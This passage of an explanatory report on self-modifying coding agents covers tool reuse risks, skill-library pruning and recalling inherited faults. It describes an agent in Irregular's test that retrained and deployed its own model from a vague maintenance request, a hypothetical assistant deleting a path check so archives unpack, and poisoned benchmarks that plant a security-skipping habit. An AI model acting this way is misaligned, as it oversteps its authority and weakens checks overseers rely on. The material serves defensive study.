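| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

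Each gain is modest, and the researchers took the basic program's results from earlier work instead of rerunning it. But the gain appears with all four models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On a set of 60 problems, Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0%, compared with 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0% for Robeyns and colleagues' agent. Its lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine is only five problems. Its cost advantage is clearer, because it needs no search beforehand, while Xia and colleagues put the cost of a single Darwin Gödel Machine run at about $22,000.

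If the company deletes a tool after the one job it was made for, the tool's faults cannot directly affect later jobs, which is an advantage for an overseer. However, the benchmark scores measure only whether the final patch worked, not what else the tools did during the job.

### Unsafe tools, and safe tools used unsafely

The risk grows when an agent keeps a tool and uses it again. Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks, each built around a different type of security weakness. In each pair, the first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second was similar, but carelessness could cause harm. In one pair, the agent first had to extract an archive into a folder. It then received another archive, which might contain a path designed to write a file outside that folder.

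A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, looked for unsafe behaviour in the second task and attributed it either to an insecure tool or to the agent using a sound tool without a necessary check.

| Model | Unsafe in total | Insecure tool | Sound tool, unsafe use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
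| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
| Average | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% |

The eight results average 65.5%. The paper's introduction gives over 76% for agents built on leading models, but that is GPT-4o's result, the worst of the eight.

Almost half of the unsafe outcomes came from sound tools, so a perfect inspection of every new tool would have prevented only about 53% of these outcomes. In another case, which the researchers wrote by hand, an agent made a tool to remove personal details from customer data. The tool looked for a fixed list of details, such as names and phone numbers. When the agent later used it on medical data, it left in ages and postcodes, which can help to identify a patient. A reviewer could have been right to approve the tool for its first use.

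With only 25 cases, these percentages are rough. A result of 17 unsafe cases out of 25 is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 83%. The gap between the best and worst models is five cases, which may be chance. Testing eight models does not solve the problem, because all of them were tested on the same 25 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result, but it was also the judge and may have graded its own work leniently.

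The researchers chose every pair of tasks to expose a weakness, so the 65.5% figure doesn't estimate how often self-made tools cause harm in daily work. The main results also don't show how often the same agents would have handled the second task unsafely without an earlier tool, so it's unclear how much reuse itself added to the problem. The experiment is still good evidence that leading models of 2025 often missed security problems when they made and reused tools.

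Shao and colleagues propose checking tools at two stages. A program would scan a tool's code for known weaknesses before the agent could store it, and a model would reassess the tool's safety before each use in a new setting. This fits their finding that inspecting new tools is not enough, but they did not test the proposal.

### Repairs that use outside code

An agent can also replace a broken tool with one from the internet. Shao and colleagues tested whether agents notice hidden dangers in such code by inserting malicious code into eight popular software projects, which produced 371 samples. They gave each project to a model as text, asked the model to turn it into a tool, and counted how often the model refused.

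Qwen3-235B, the best of six models, refused 27 of 371 samples (7.28%). GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 refused one each. The introduction gives the rate at which agents fail to reject malicious tools as "nearly 93%", but that is the best model's rate. The average for all six is about 97%.

When the prompt told the models to assess the project first and refuse if it was unsafe, Qwen3-235B refused 69.0% of the samples, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 68.5%, up from 2.70%. The models could apparently recognise many of the dangers but did not check for them unless instructed to. The prompt may instead have made them more likely to refuse any project, safe or not. A test on harmless projects would show whether it did.

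Even with the prompt, Qwen3-235B accepted 115 of the 371 malicious samples, or 31%. If each of ten poisoned projects independently had a 31% chance of being accepted, the chance of accepting at least one would be 1 − 0.69¹⁰, or about 98%. The samples come from only eight projects, so results on other software could differ.

Liu and colleagues returned to the problem in their 2026 risk report, which covers models available through January of that year. They found that unsafe tool reuse persisted at "non-negligible levels" and that, as with memory, prompts gave "only superficial protection". A prompt that raises refusals tenfold is useful, but the company should still control which outside code can enter the sandbox, for example by allowing only packages that a person has approved.

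### An agent that replaced its own model

A repair can also affect more than anyone intended. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by Irregular, a lab that tests the security of AI systems, describes a coding agent with an ordinary maintenance job that retrained an open-weights model and put the new version into use. The model powered both the application the agent was maintaining and future instances of the agent.

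According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the application translated plain-language requests into "kelp", a query language Irregular invented for the test. The model came from Alibaba's Qwen family. According to the instructions, users were getting wrong answers to kelp queries. The instructions continued, "Make sure it handles them. You have full shell access." They included nothing about training or replacing a model.

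These instructions arguably authorised what the agent did. They specified a result and gave the agent broad means of reaching it. The language was fictional, so the model could not have learned it before, and teaching it to the model was a direct way to correct the answers. Irregular defines agentic self-modification as replacing the deployed model without an explicit instruction to train, update weights or deploy a new one. The lack of such an instruction doesn't establish that the agent exceeded its authority, since people rarely spell out every step of a maintenance job.

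The argument against is that access does not imply permission. Full shell access might also have let the agent delete the repository, but nobody would say the instructions authorised that. The request concerned one application's queries, but the new model also changed the agent, whose behaviour nobody had complained about.

The answer depends mainly on whether permission to fix one system covers a part it shares with another. In most companies, an engineer who wants to change a shared component asks the people responsible for the other systems that use it. By that standard, retraining a model for the application was arguably within the agent's authority, but replacing its own model was not. If the application had used its own copy of the model, the same repair would have been much less worrying.

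The agent did not break an explicit rule, so this is weak evidence that agents will defy clear limits. It is better evidence that a vague request combined with broad access can lead to a far-reaching change. The test shows that such a change is possible under the conditions Irregular created, but not that it is common.

The retrained model could also reproduce three of the six made-up values that Irregular had planted in its training data: a fake access key, an email address and a home address. A repair of this kind can therefore expose private details to anyone who can query the model, even if they have no access to the original records. Irregular also found that retraining by an agent can remove restrictions a model has learned.

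Irregular's report calls for controls wherever an agent has access to weights, training tools and a way to deploy the result. This agent needed all three to complete its repair. The coding assistant has no way to deploy a modified model, because an outside program accepts calls to only one approved version. The company should still specify what a repair may change, since an agent can do a lot of damage with less powerful tools.

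### A quick repair that removes the path check

Suppose customers attach archives of log files to their bug reports, and the coding assistant has a tool that unpacks the archives into a working folder. File names inside an archive can include a path. In `../outside.txt`, the two dots stand for the folder above, so without a check the tool would write that file outside the working folder. The programmer who wrote the tool added a path check, which rejects any archive containing a file name with two dots in a row.

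One day the tool rejects an archive because it contains `server..old.log`. The name is harmless because the dots are just part of it. The assistant needs the logs, so it deletes the line of code that caused the error. The archive now unpacks, and the assistant fixes the customer's bug.

The company could test three versions of the tool on six archives:

| Test | Old tool | Quick repair | Sound repair |
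|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacks an ordinary archive with several folders | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Reports an error for a damaged archive | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Unpacks `server..old.log` | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Rejects `../outside.txt` | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Rejects `/home/dev/outside.txt` | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rejects a file that would pass through a link to an outside folder | Fails | Fails | Passes |

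An assistant that tests only whether the tool unpacks archives and reports damaged ones will run something like the first three tests. The tool passes two of these before the quick repair and all three after it, so the repair looks like an improvement.

The fourth test catches the fault. It has the tool unpack an archive containing `../outside.txt`. The tool passes only if it returns an error and no new file appears in the parent folder. The test must check for the file because a tool could write it and then report an error.

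The fault could affect every later job. If the assistant's memory file is in the folder above and the tool's account can overwrite it, an attacker could send an archive containing a file with the same name and path. The tool would replace the assistant's notes with the attacker's text, and the control program would load that text at the start of each job that followed.

A sound repair keeps the purpose of the check and changes how it works. Before writing each file, the repaired tool works out the file's full destination path and rejects the archive if that path is outside the working folder. It accepts a file named `server..old.log`, which would stay inside the folder, but rejects an archive containing `../outside.txt`, which would be written outside it.

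This version also closes two gaps in the old check. The old check missed paths such as `/home/dev/outside.txt`, which lead out of the working folder without containing two dots in a row. It also missed archives that create a link to an outside folder and then write a file through it. To catch these, the tool has to follow links when it works out the path, and it must do so immediately before each write, because the link may not exist until the tool has unpacked the first part of the archive.

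Six tests do not cover every trick an archive can contain. If a well-maintained library offers a safe extraction function, the assistant should use that instead of writing its own check.

### A procedure for repairs

The following steps would stop the quick repair and let the sound one through:

1. Reproduce the fault. The assistant runs the old tool on the rejected archive in a sandbox, and the archive becomes a permanent test. Someone also has to decide whether the tool was wrong to reject it. If the archive had contained `../outside.txt`, the error would have been correct and there would be nothing to repair.

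2. State the permitted scope. Before the assistant starts, a person writes down what it may change and what must stay true. Here the scope could be: "Change how the extraction tool recognises unsafe paths. It must never write outside the working folder. Do not change other tools, tests, permissions or the model." Under this scope, deleting the check is clearly a violation. Irregular's agent had no comparable limit.

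3. Patch a copy. The tool in use stays as it is while the assistant works on the repair. If the customer's bug is urgent, a programmer can inspect and unpack that one archive by hand.

4. Run tests that the agent cannot edit. These include the tool's old tests, the newly rejected archive and a set of archives that the tool must refuse. The assistant may add tests of its own, but they do not replace the protected ones. The evaluator should look for stray files with the operating system's own commands, because the repaired tool might not report them.

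5. Compare permissions. A list of settings is not enough, because the quick repair does not change any. The tool runs under the same account as before, but the check that kept it inside one folder is gone, so it can now write wherever that account can. The company should run both versions on the same archives and have the operating system record every file they write and every network connection they open.

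6. Review the change. The reviewer compares the two versions line by line and asks why each deleted line was there. A note beside the original check, such as "stops archives from overwriting files elsewhere", would make this much easier. A repair that removes or weakens a check should always go to a person.

7. Release it to limited use. The repaired tool could first handle only archives from the company's own staff. The approval should name the use it covers, in this case unpacking log files into an empty folder. If the assistant later wants to use the tool on database backups, it needs a new check, since many of the failures in Shao and colleagues' experiment came from sound tools in unsuitable settings.

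8. Keep the old version. If the new one fails, the company can switch back within minutes. That doesn't undo anything the new tool has already done, so the company also needs a record of which jobs used it and which files it wrote.

The procedure might take a programmer an hour or two, which is reasonable for a tool that will handle thousands of archives. That is far too long to spend on each of the dozens of small scripts that an agent like Live-SWE-agent may write, and it would remove most of the benefit that Xia and colleagues measured.

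The company can therefore let the coding assistant write temporary scripts freely, as long as they run in a sandbox that contains only the current job's files and are deleted when the job ends. The scripts should not have write access to the assistant's memory or permanent tools. If the assistant wants to keep a script, or to repair a tool that other jobs rely on, it has to follow the procedure. A temporary script can still spoil the patch it helps to write, but that patch goes through the company's usual tests and code review before it reaches customers.

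## Retiring proven parts and removing inherited faults

After a year in use, the coding assistant will have collected many tools, prompts and notes that passed every check when they were added. A proven artifact is a tool, prompt or configuration that has passed its tests and has a record of successful use. The company needs a rule for how long that record counts, and a way to remove a proven artifact that turns out to be faulty.

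### Why a good record expires

A test result shows how a tool worked with one model, on certain tasks, alongside certain other software. An instruction that helped the old model may hinder a new one. Connected software also changes. If a logging service adds a column to its reports, a tool that reads the fourth column may return the wrong number without raising an error. The tasks can change too, as they did when the tool that removed names from customer data was used on medical records and left the postcodes in.

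A long record can hide such a change. Suppose a tool succeeded in 90 of its first 100 jobs, and then a software update broke it completely. After three failures its lifetime success rate is still 87%, and the rate falls to 50% only after 80 failures in a row.

Giving recent results more weight helps. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, describe a system that manages an agent's library of skills, which are short instructions that the agent loads for particular kinds of task. After each batch of tasks, SELM updates a skill's usefulness score u by

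u ← 0.6u + 0.4r,

where r is the average result of the tasks that used the skill. Three batches of nothing but failures bring a score of 0.9 down to 0.19. A batch of unusually hard tasks lowers the score as well, so the weight is a compromise. On spreadsheet tasks, SELM reached 56.5% accuracy with a weight of 0.4 on new results, about 55% with 0.2 or 0.6, and 52–53% with 0.1 or 0.8.

Some records were misleading from the start, since a lucky score from the search stays on file until someone tests the variant again.

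An unused tool carries a different risk. For example, the assistant may have used a tool last spring to move customer records between two databases. Nobody has needed the tool since, but its access key still works, and an instruction planted in a bug report could lead the assistant to call it.

Skills with a good record can also crowd out newer ones. When SELM chooses skills for a task, it gives 40% of the weight to how well a skill matches the task and 60% to its past usefulness. An old skill with a match of 0.6 and a usefulness of 0.8 scores 0.72, while a new one with a match of 0.9 and a usefulness of 0.5 scores only 0.66. SELM loads three skills per task, which gives new ones some chance, but in a crowded library a new skill may never be tried. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for skills that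 the agent has rarely selected, and the bonus shrinks with use.

### What deletion can cost

Some tools are valuable because they do jobs that rarely come up. A tool that converts a company's year-end accounts will look useless in June. An old tool may also be the only fallback when its replacement fails. A weak variant may be the ancestor of a strong one, as happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine's search.

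These reasons justify keeping a part in storage, but not in use. Storing a few thousand files costs almost nothing, but every tool on the assistant's list takes up space in the prompt, gives the model another option to choose by mistake, and may have access to something valuable.

### Removing the oldest variant

A search can benefit from removing variants that still look good. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) evolved designs for neural networks that classify images. Their search held a population of 100 trained networks. In each round it drew 25 at random, altered a copy of the most accurate one, trained the copy and added it to the population. To keep the population at 100, it then removed the oldest network in the whole population, however accurate it was, a method called ageing evolution. A standard search would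 instead remove the worst of the 25.

The rule exists because training is partly random, so a mediocre design sometimes produces an accurate network by luck. If the search removes only the worst networks, the lucky one can stay for the whole run and produce many offspring. Under ageing evolution, a design can last only if new networks inherit it, and each of them must train from scratch and do well again.

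A small search on the coding assistant illustrates the effect. The population has 20 variants, and each tournament draws five at random, with repeats allowed. Variant A fixes 30 of the 60 old bugs on average, but it scored 38 in its only test. A variant with that average scores 38 or higher about one time in forty. If no other variant has scored as high, A wins every tournament it is drawn for, which is about 23% of all tournaments (1 − 0.95⁵).

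| | Remove the worst | Remove the oldest |
|---|---|---|
| A's expected children after 20 rounds | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| A's expected children after 200 rounds, if nothing beats its score | 45 | 4.5 |

Most of A's children will score around 30, so the search wastes 45 tests on them under the first rule and about five under the second.

The rule also removes good variants. Variant B really fixes 38 bugs on average, but the rule still removes it after 20 rounds. If three in four edits make a variant worse, there is a 31% chance that B will be removed before it produces a child as good as itself. Variants with low scores have even less time to prove useful. One that stays in 15th place out of 20 has only about a 3% chance of becoming a parent.

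Real and colleagues limited this loss by recording every network in a separate history and choosing the winner from it. The company can do the same by removing old variants from the population but keeping them in the archive. It should then retest the finalists, because the highest score in the archive may be A's lucky score.

Real and colleagues compared the two rules on five combinations of image data and possible designs. Ageing evolution gave significantly higher accuracy in all but one, where the runs were extremely short. They also built an artificial problem in which the only difficulty was random error in the scores. Ageing evolution never did worse there, and it did better as the problem grew larger. They still call their explanation speculation with circumstantial support, and they tested image classifiers, not agents.

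For the coding assistant, the company can correct a lucky score more directly by running A again on sixty fresh bugs, which takes one test instead of four or five on its children. Ageing is a reasonable way to decide which variants may become parents when retesting is impractical. It is a poor rule for tools in live use, because a tool such as a check that stops archives from overwriting files does not get worse with age.

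### Experiments on pruning skill libraries

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to manage an agent's growing library of skills. The agent attempted the same task 50 or 100 times in a row, received a score after each attempt and could save lessons as skills. One version deleted any skill that the agent had not selected for five attempts in a row, another merged similar skills, and a third turned successful skills into standing rules that went into every prompt. The researchers ran every version with three models on ten data-science competitions and 50 tasks that required fast code for graphics processors.

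Deletion improved results by an average of 4.1% over a library that only grew, compared with 3.0% for standing rules and 2.2% for merging. With one model on the competitions, the library had 31 skills at the end of a run with deletion and 312 when left unmanaged. Tam and colleagues say standing rules had a weaker result because a rule stays in force after the solution has changed and the original lesson no longer applies.

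Deletion helped more when the model used its skill library more. The open-weights model gpt-oss-120b loaded six or seven skills per attempt, and deletion improved its results by 4.7% on the competitions and 6.8% on the coding tasks. The gains were 1.0% and 4.6% for gpt-6-sol, which loaded about one skill every two attempts.

Each task began with an empty library, so deleting a skill could not hurt the agent's work on a different task. The company's assistant, however, could lose a tool that a later job needs. If one job in 50 needs a certain tool, there is a 90% chance that none of the next five jobs will need it, and the rule would then delete it. To keep the risk of deleting the tool before its next use below 5%, the company would have to wait about 150 jobs. The waiting time should therefore depend on how often a tool is needed.

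*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) uses the term "skill technical debt" for duplicates, outdated skills and missing checks that each do little harm but together make a skill library less reliable. Its system retires a rarely useful skill only if the library contains a duplicate of it. The paper also measures the effect of switching off part of the library's maintenance, and the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a system called AutoRefine.

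| System and tasks | What the researchers switched off | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOps, household tasks | Retirement | 79.5% | 73.2% |
| SkillOps, household tasks | All maintenance between tasks | 79.5% | 71.9% |
| SELM, spreadsheets | List of retired skills that may not return | 56.5% | 50.4% |
| SELM, spreadsheets | Test before accepting an update | 56.5% | 42.5% |
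| AutoRefine, travel planning | Pruning and merging | 35.6% | 31.1% |

Without pruning and merging, AutoRefine's library grew to 4.5 times its size, and the measured utilisation of its skills fell from 0.71 to 0.08. According to the survey, maintenance may not be worthwhile in very short runs.

The SkillOps result calls for some caution because the household tasks were text only and a plan counted as successful only if it exactly matched a reference sequence of actions. When Song and colleagues maintained the library for seven other agents, success rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points. A company that adds pruning to an existing agent should expect a gain closer to these than to the six- or eight-point drop in the table.

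For SELM, testing each update mattered more than blocking the return of retired skills. In a run with a small model, adding skills did not help by itself. The library grew from five skills to ten while accuracy on the tasks used to choose updates stayed at 17.5%. In the next round, SELM added two skills and marked down four, and accuracy rose to 30.0%.

The pruning rules look mainly at use, duplication and failure, so a popular tool that leaks passwords would pass all of them.

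### Finding out whether a tool still helps

Usage counts and success rates can mislead because an agent often loads several skills for one job. If the job succeeds, every loaded skill gets credit, including any that made no difference. A skill that the agent uses only on easy jobs also looks better than it is.

Zhu and colleagues address both problems with a randomised experiment. While training a model, their system attempts each task several times, randomly including or withholding each selected skill on each attempt. A skill's utility is the success rate with it minus the success rate without it. Because both rates come from the same tasks, difficult tasks do not distort the comparison.

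The success rate without the skill is informative on its own, as this invented example for the coding assistant shows:

| Part | Success with it | Success without it | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code search | 34 of 40 | 22 of 40 | It helps: keep it |
| Reminder to run the tests | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 | The model no longer needs it: retire it |
| Date converter | 8 of 40 | 8 of 40 | It doesn't help, and the jobs still fail: repair or replace it |
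| Log summariser | 18 of 40 | 30 of 40 | It does harm: remove it |

The reminder and the converter both have a utility of zero but need different treatment. Forty attempts are too few for a firm decision about either, because the true difference could be about 17 percentage points in either direction. Zhu and colleagues' system protects a new skill until it has enough comparisons, and removes a skill as harmful only if its utility is below zero even after allowing for uncertainty.

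The company must not use this method to decide whether to retire safety checks. A path check never helps the assistant finish a job and sometimes stops it, so its measured utility is zero or negative. The company should exempt such checks from the experiment and withhold other parts only in the sandbox.

*Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (2026) describes a simpler rule, which acts on a skill's failure rate only after a minimum number of uses. The minimum is sensible because a tool that normally fails one job in ten will fail at least two of its first three about 3% of the time. Without a minimum, a company with 100 such tools would wrongly remove about three. The rule also allows a higher failure rate for skills that have been in the library longer, the opposite of ageing evolution. This protects a reliable tool from a short run of bad luck. But an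 old tool has also had the most time to become incompatible with the software around it, so the company should not extend this allowance to a tool when that software has just changed.

### Active, retired and quarantined parts

Tools that nobody needs should be handled differently from tools that may be dangerous. Retirement takes an artifact out of use or selection but keeps its record. Quarantine is retirement for a suspected fault, and it also blocks reuse and further copying.

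| State | May the assistant use it? | May the search copy it? | How it returns to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Yes | Yes | – |
| Retired but restorable | No | Only if the company allows it | It passes current tests with the current model |
| Quarantined | No | No | A person identifies the fault or rules it out, and the part then passes new tests |

SELM puts all the skills it retires on one list, called a graveyard, and blocks their names, so a skill with the same content could still come back under another name. Zhu and colleagues let a skill that the model has outgrown return if later failures show a need for it, but they ban harmful skills permanently. Their system also compares each new skill's content with that of the harmful ones and rejects close matches. The company's quarantine should check content too, since an agent that recreates a tool may well give it a new name.

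### When and how to withdraw a part

Some events should trigger a new test without waiting for a scheduled review:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new model version | Retest the active parts with it, and run some tasks without each part |
| A connected program or file format changes | Retest the tools that rely on it |
| Someone wants to use a tool for a new kind of job | Test it for that job |
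| Recent failures rise well above the usual rate | Retest it, then repair or retire it |
| A tool goes unused for much longer than normal | Remove its permissions and retire it |
| A part fails a safety test, or someone reports a security fault | Quarantine it at once, then investigate |

If the company wants to replace the assistant's code search with a better one, for example, it can withdraw the old one in this order:

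1. **Find the dependents.** An engineer looks for the tool's name in code, prompts and notes, and checks the external logs for actual calls. The logs might show that a script for monthly releases also uses it.
2. **Test the replacement.** It has to work for every dependent, including the release script, as well as pass its own tests.
3. **Switch.** A small share of jobs moves first, and the old tool stays available.
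4. **Watch.** The trial has to last long enough to include the rarest use. In this case, a week would miss the release script.
5. **Remove permissions.** The administrator cancels the old tool's keys and access rights, then runs the tool once to confirm that the system refuses it.
6. **Keep the record.** The archive holds the code, its tests, the model version and the reason for retirement. "Replaced by a faster tool" and "wrote passwords to a log" call for different decisions if someone later wants it back.

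For a suspected security fault, the fifth step comes first. This may break the release script, but a late release usually does less harm than leaving the faulty tool with its access.

### A bad habit that outlasts its reward

People can easily switch off a faulty tool if they know where it is. A fault that an agent has written into its own instructions is harder to remove, and further evolution may not help.

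Roesner and Kohno studied what happens when an outsider supplies the benchmark that guides a search. They used poisoned benchmarks, which are test sets designed to teach a bad habit, on three self-modifying agents: the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents, and Robeyns and colleagues' coding agent. In the main experiment, the habit was writing code without a standard security check that the starting agents normally included.

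After evolution, each agent made three attempts at each of ten ordinary tasks that didn't call for skipping the check. In every run where the attack worked, all 30 outputs skipped it. Agents that had evolved on clean versions of the benchmarks never skipped it. The omission also appeared in 10 to 15 of 15 outputs for larger programs where the check was a minor detail.

The attack worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine only after the researchers changed the prompt that proposes improvements, which an outside attacker could not do. Even then, it worked with only one of three models. Roesner and Kohno think the original prompt made the system harder to attack because it asks for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks.

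The committee of three AI reviewers in Robeyns and colleagues' agent approved the harmful changes. In one run, the agent had called the new instruction a "security anti-pattern", but the reviewers only asked for simpler wording. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer whose only job was security. It approved the first harmful change but blocked the second, and after that all the outputs were safe.

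They then took one contaminated agent from each system, removed the poisoned benchmark and let the agent evolve for between four and ten more generations on other tests. The table shows how many of 30 outputs on ordinary tasks still skipped the check:

| System | Clean tests | General security tests | Tests aimed at the known fault | The faulty part after the aimed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | 28 | 27 | 8 | Still there, beside a new safe tool |
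| Robeyns and colleagues' agent | 30 | 30 | 0 | Still there, but limited to certain cases |
| Hyperagents | 30 | 30 | 0 | Removed |

Clean tests had almost no effect because they stopped rewarding the fault but didn't penalise it. A search selects against an instruction only if variants without it score higher. On the clean tests, an agent that skips the check scores as well as one that includes it, so the faulty instruction disappears only if an edit happens to delete it. An untested safe habit can be lost by the same kind of accident.

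The failure of the general security tests is more surprising, because Roesner and Kohno had added a task that needed the missing check. But the task's wording did not mention the situation that triggered the habit, and the agent passed it about half the time without using the faulty part, so the task did little to favor versions without that part. If one of the coding assistant's sixty tests depends on a fault, and the faulty version passes it half the time, removing the fault adds half a point on average, while chance alone typically moves the score by nearly four.

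These results come from one contaminated agent per system, so they show that a habit can persist but not how often it would. A result of 0 out of 30 is also compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. The practical lesson for the company is to delete a known fault directly and then test for it, because evolution left the faulty part in two of the three agents even when the tests were aimed at the fault.

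### Recalling a faulty tool

Lineage records can help a company find every agent that inherited a fault, much as a car maker's records help it recall every car with a faulty brake. In the example below, the quick repair from the previous section, which deleted the path check from the tool that unpacks archives, enters the search at generation 12. The company discovers the fault at generation 15, when variant 15A is in use.

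| Variant | Parents | Unpacking tool | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11A | 10A | Original, with the path check | Restore |
| 12A | 11A | Check deleted | Quarantine |
| 13A | 12A | Faulty copy | Quarantine |
| 13B | 12B | Original | Test and keep |
| 14A | 13B and 13A | Faulty, from 13A | Quarantine |
| 14B | 13B and 13A | Original, from 13B | Quarantine until tested |
| 15A, in use | 14A | Faulty copy | Withdraw and quarantine |
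| 15B | 13A | Rewritten by the agent | Quarantine until tested |

The company first pauses the search, takes 15A out of use and removes the tool's write access. It then runs a program to list 12A's descendants. The list starts with 12A, and each pass adds every variant that has at least one parent already on it. The program stops when a pass adds nothing. The first pass adds 13A, the second adds 14A, 14B and 15B, and the third adds 15A.

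Variant 14A came from crossover, so the archive must record both parents. If the archive listed only 13B, which supplied most of the code, the trace would miss 14A and 15A, the version programmers were using.

Next, the company searches the whole archive for copies of the faulty file. A program can compute a short fingerprint of the file's content and compare it with the fingerprint of every stored tool. This finds exact copies even where the lineage record is incomplete, but it misses a copy that differs by a single space. Running the tool is the most reliable check, so any variant that might return to use or selection has to pass the previous section's test with `../outside.txt`.

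All six variants on the list go into quarantine until this test is complete. A descendant does not necessarily have the fault. Variant 14B inherited the original tool from 13B, and the agent rewrote the tool in 15B, perhaps with a sound check. But 14B may also have inherited a prompt from 13A that was written around the faulty tool, so passing this test alone should not automatically release it.

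Variant 11A is the last approved version before the fault. The company restores it with its notes from that time and the same version of the language model, then repeats the performance and safety tests. The tests may reveal problems, because the original path check has the two gaps that the sound repair closes, and nobody was testing for them when the company approved 11A. Calling a variant "clean" means only that it lacks the fault people were looking for. The company could put 11A into use with the unpacking tool switched off and have a programmer unpack archives by hand until the sound repair passes its tests.

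Before restarting the search, the company must add the new archive tests to the evaluator and rescore the stored variants. Otherwise the search could easily make the same change again. An engineer can keep the useful changes made since generation 12 by applying them to 11A one at a time and testing each result as a new variant.

The company also has to go through its record of the faulty tool's jobs and check for files that the tool overwrote.

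### What lineage records miss

A lineage record follows copies from parent to child, but faults can spread in other ways. Suppose 13A wrote a note in a memory file that all variants share: "The path check rejects valid archives. Removing it fixes the problem." A child of 13B reads the note and deletes the check from its own tool. None of its ancestors is on the recall list, and its file may differ from the faulty one by a few characters. The trace and the fingerprint would both miss the fault, but the test with `../outside.txt` would catch it.

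The company can trace such a note by recording which variant and job wrote it and which later jobs loaded it. If the note proves harmful, the team deletes it and retests every variant that changed after reading it. The team must also check any notes written during jobs that loaded it, since they may repeat its advice in other words.

A programmer may also copy a faulty tool into another project, which the search's records do not cover. The same language model may make the same mistake in two unrelated lineages, just as McAndrews's models all produced the same wrong name. And if the fault was already in the starting agent, tracing it back to the first entry in the archive will not turn up a clean ancestor to restore.

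A fault is hardest to remove after retraining. If the company has trained a model on records of the assistant's past jobs, the faulty habit may be in the weights, where the team can't trace it to a particular file or line of code. The team would then have to restore the model from before that training, or remove the affected jobs from the records and train again.
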